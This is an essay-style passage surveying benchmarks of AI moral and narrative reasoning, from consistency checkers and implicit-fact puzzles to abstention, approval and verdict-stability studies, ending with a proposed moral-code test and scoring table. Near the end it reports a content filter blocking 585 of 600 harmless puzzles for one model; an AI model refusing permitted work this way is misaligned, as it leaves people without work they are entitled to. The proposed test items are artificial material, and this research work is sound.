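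AI checkers are not fully reliable. In *Shared Worlds, Private Minds* (2026), human readers reviewed 36 stories that a checker had already examined. They confirmed four of the eight errors it had reported and found one it had missed. Length is also still a problem. *Scaling Long-Form Story Generation via Narrative State Tracking* (2026) reports that a checker cannot list every contradiction in a story of 50,000 or 100,000 words, so such stories look more consistent than they are. In *When Stories Evolve* (2026), AI agents continued stories for twenty steps. A test that stopped after ten would have missed 56 per cent of the contradictions in the strongest models' stories. A moral fiction based on inherited morality would be far longer than any of these stories.

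*EnigmaForge* (Eisner, 2026) tests something closer to implicit truth. Each puzzle is a bundle of invented letters, receipts and notes. In one, a note implies that if a crate was marked "Halden", the watch rotation was 4, and the caption on a print reveals that the crate was marked "Halden". The bundle never states the rotation, so a reader has to combine the two clues. Some puzzles also require outside knowledge, such as when penicillin was discovered. A program proves that each puzzle has exactly one solution and that removing any clue would allow a second.

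Eisner gave 600 of these puzzles to 25 recent models. He scored the facts they recovered on a scale where 1 means a model found every fact and added no false ones. GPT-6 Sol scored 0.966. Copying only the facts the documents state directly would score 0.737, so GPT-6 Sol must have inferred most of the others. Eisner has no scores for people, but the result is good evidence that the best current models can work out unstated facts in short texts.

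A system might still do well on such puzzles by relying on what is usually true. Albright, Muktadir and colleagues (2026), in *Absurd World*, tried to rule this out by changing the rules of a football shoot-out. In one version, a team scores when it misses the net, and in another, the team with the lowest score wins. Models read a commentary and had to name the winner. The two reasoning models in the study were always right, while the other twelve averaged around 90 per cent. The task is very easy and the models are old, but the idea is useful for testing moral judgement, because a judge who had memorised the usual verdicts would go wrong when a fiction departed from them.

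*DeonticBench* (2026) applies a similar idea to real rules about what people must, may and must not do, with 6,232 tasks based on statutes and policies. A model can translate the rules and the facts of a case into Prolog, a programming language for logic, and a computer then works out what follows. As with writing a moral fiction in Lean, a mistake in the translation can make the answer wrong.

EnigmaForge and the shoot-out always have an answer, so neither shows whether a system can recognise when a text gives none. The best evidence on that comes from law. Demir (2026), in *Commit or Abstain?*, used 5,314 passages in which an American court cites an earlier case. The system has to choose, from five options, what the court took the earlier case to have decided. Demir added a sixth option, "none of these", and in 1,670 passages replaced the right answer with a similar but wrong one from another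 case.

On the original task, the best text-generating model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, was right 88 per cent of the time. When the right answer was missing, it still picked a wrong one 38 per cent of the time, and GPT-4o-mini did so 86 per cent of the time. Demir ran these text-generating models at their lowest reasoning settings, so they might do better at higher ones. Jev, which returns a probability for each option instead of writing text, picked a wrong answer least often when the right one was missing (30 per cent), but it also answered "none of these" for 26 per cent of the passages that did have a right answer. Both kinds of mistake would matter to someone trying to find out whether a moral fiction leaves questions about the settlers unanswered.

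### Approval, coverage and stability

Tests of moral judgment have no comparable right answers, so researchers measure other things. Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026), in *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, measured approval. They took twenty dilemmas from The Ethicist, a *New York Times* column by the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, and had GPT-4 write its own advice on each after seeing one example of Appiah's style. Members of the public, business students, and a panel of academics and clergy then judged his advice and GPT-4's without knowing who had written it. They rated the two about equally useful but, when they had to choose, preferred GPT-4's 57 per cent of the time. The panel preferred it 55.5 per cent of the time, but was too small for this to show a real preference.

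People can approve of advice because it is tactful or because they already agreed with it. They might well like a current model's advice better than that of GPT-4, which is an old model, but this wouldn't show that the advice was more correct. The House of Commons would have given Lenman's speaker for women's votes poor ratings even if the members' own principles supported the speaker's case. A second experiment by Meincke and colleagues suggests that approval depends only loosely on content. People who didn't know the sources preferred GPT-4's advice about 54 per cent of the time, compared with about 47 per cent for people who did. The advice came from the same two sources on the same dilemmas, so what was true in anyone's moral fiction had not changed.

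*MoReBench* (2025) scores a model's reasoning as well as its conclusion. Experts wrote 23,018 criteria for good answers to 1,000 moral cases. A criterion might be that the answer identifies a certain consideration or explains how two considerations interact. An AI judge decides which criteria each answer meets. Models did not do especially well. In *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, Zhu and Lazar (2026) rescored thirteen models on the 500 public cases, and the models averaged 70.9 out of 100.

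Zhu and Lazar think this makes the models look worse than they are. They gave models the experts' job of writing criteria for a case. The lists by three leading models covered 83.6 to 89.0 per cent of the experts' criteria. Zhu and Lazar also found that 44 per cent of the experts' criteria broke the benchmark's rule against being too specific. After they had AI models reword these criteria, the average score rose to 89.3.

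They are probably right that the wording held scores down, but the new scores barely differ between models. Gemma 3 4B, which is small enough to run on a laptop, scored 89.0, and GPT-5.4 scored 89.9. It seems more likely that the test measures only the easy part of moral reasoning than that moral reasoning takes much less ability than we thought. The criteria mostly capture coverage, meaning how many relevant considerations an answer mentions. A judge could list every argument for and against the settlers and still not know which verdict follows from the fiction. Zhu and Lazar accept that their method cannot establish whether a model's recommendation fits its reasoning.

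Other researchers measure *stability*. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, collected 2,939 dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. They edited each dilemma in several ways and asked four models who was at fault. Small edits, such as changing the weather, changed 7.5 per cent of the verdicts, about as many as changed when a model answered the same question twice. Retelling the dilemma from a different point of view changed 24.3 per cent.

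Changes to the instructions often mattered as much or more. When models had to explain themselves before giving a verdict instead of afterwards, 22.8 per cent of verdicts changed. When models received only the dilemma, without being asked to judge it, they gave no verdict 21 per cent of the time, compared with 2 per cent or less in two of the versions that asked for one. So models will usually give a verdict when a test requires one, even if they would not otherwise have offered it.

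These results do reveal some mistakes. If two versions of a dilemma describe the same facts, the same verdict is true of both in any consistent moral fiction. A system that changes its verdict is therefore wrong at least once, and wrong twice if the fiction does not settle the question. If the verdict changes in 24.3 per cent of pairs, at least 12 per cent of all verdicts must be wrong. This assumes that changing the point of view does not change the facts, which is not obvious. Readers may reasonably trust a man's account of his own behaviour less than a third person's, as with Humbert Humbert in *Lolita*.

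Newer models are more stable, at least on a small test. In *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, Madur (2026) gave five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, ten dilemmas, each in two wordings. Each model gave the same verdict on both wordings for at least nine of the ten. Madur also compared the models' verdicts on 100 scenarios. All five agreed on 79, and agreement on the other 21 was close to chance. Madur had no correct answers to compare the verdicts with, so the study can't show which models were wrong when they disagreed. Even when all five agree, they may have learned the same mistake from similar training data.

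Verdicts can be stable without being accurate, since a judge who condemned everything would never change a verdict. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) reports a milder case, in which training made a model's verdicts more stable but barely reduced its tendency to side with whoever was telling the story. Before training, the model changed its verdict in 14.3 per cent of ambiguous cases when the options appeared in the opposite order. After training, it did so in 6.6 per cent. When the researchers gave it quarrels told from each side in turn, it took the narrator's side both times in 45.3 per cent of them before training and 44.0 per cent after.

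Van Nuenen and Sachdeva remark that correctness is undefined in moral judgment. That is true of their Reddit dilemmas, because nobody has specified which moral claims count as given or how to extend them to new cases. A fictionalist can specify both, which makes correctness as well defined as in a logic puzzle.

### A test with right answers

The following test is this reference's own proposal, and nobody has run it. The testers first write a short moral code, such as this one.

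1. Taking something that belongs to another person without that person's permission is wrong.
2. Taking food to feed a hungry child is not wrong.
3. Whistling outdoors after sunset is wrong.

The third rule is deliberately silly so that, like the football rules, it distinguishes a system that follows the code from one that repeats ordinary moral opinions.

The testers also choose a rule of generation before they write any cases. In the simplest version, a verdict is true in the fiction if it follows from a rule in the code, the description of the case, and a list of ordinary facts such as when the sun sets. A program applies the code to each case and tries to derive both "wrong" and "not wrong". If it can derive only one, that is the answer. If it can derive both, the answer is "contradictory", and if it can derive neither, "silent". The program draws no further conclusions from a contradiction,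 so a conflict over one act doesn't make everything true in the fiction.

The test gives the system the code, the rule of generation and the case, but the system has to supply the ordinary facts itself. A correct answer earns one point. An incorrect "wrong" or "not wrong" loses a point, while an incorrect "contradictory" or "silent" scores zero. This follows Demir's reasoning about law, where citing the wrong case does more harm than an unnecessary search. The table shows the score for each possible answer on six cases.

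| Case | What follows from the code | "Wrong" | "Not wrong" | "Contradictory" | "Silent" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tom whistles in his garden an hour after sunset. | Wrong, by rule 3 | 1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| Ida whistles in a street in Oslo at 5 p.m. on 21 December. | Wrong, by rule 3, because the sun has set | 1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| Vera picks wild berries that belong to nobody, to feed a hungry child. | Not wrong, by rule 2 | −1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
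| Sam takes a baker's loaf without permission, to feed a hungry child. | Wrong by rule 1 and not wrong by rule 2 | −1 | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| Paul kicks a dog because he is bored. | Nothing | −1 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| Rosa takes an umbrella that belongs to her neighbour. | Nothing, because we don't know whether she has permission | −1 | −1 | 0 | 1 |

A system that ignored the code and gave ordinary moral verdicts would probably score −4. It would be right about Vera, but it would clear Tom and Ida, condemn Paul, and give some verdict on Sam and Rosa. A system that always answered "silent" would score 2 without understanding anything. The testers should therefore also report how often a system gives a verdict where there is none and how often it misses one that exists, as Demir does.

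Changing a single fact would help show whether a system is tracking the fiction. If the testers add that Rosa's neighbour has told her not to take the umbrella, the right answer changes from "silent" to "wrong", and a system that tracks the fiction should change its answer too. If they instead add that the umbrella is green, neither the right answer nor the system's answer should change.

A full version would need many codes, some with hundreds of rules, since models have more trouble with longer texts. A program could generate new codes for each test, so that no system could have seen them in training. It would be best to write each code for the program first and then translate it into English, as Eisner does with his puzzles. People would still have to check that the English matches, because human checkers rejected nearly a third of Ahuja and colleagues' automatically altered stories. Other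 people should take the test to show whether a system does better than they do.

The testers would also have to count refusals separately from the answer "silent". Claude Fable 5.1 came last in Eisner's study because a content filter blocked 585 of the 600 puzzles before the model could answer. It scored between 0.91 and 1.00 on the 14 that got through.

This version tests only three of the six abilities a better judge might have: deduction, knowledge of the facts and recognising silence. Testing whether a system knows what a community openly believes would require a different rule of generation, closer to Analysis 2. The testers could ask a large sample of people to judge ordinary acts and to predict how others would judge them. They would then add to the fiction any verdict that nearly everyone gives and nearly everyone expects others to give. Nearly everyone thinks it is wrong to kick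 a dog out of boredom and expects others to agree, so the right answer about Paul would change from "silent" to "wrong", even though the three written rules would be the same.
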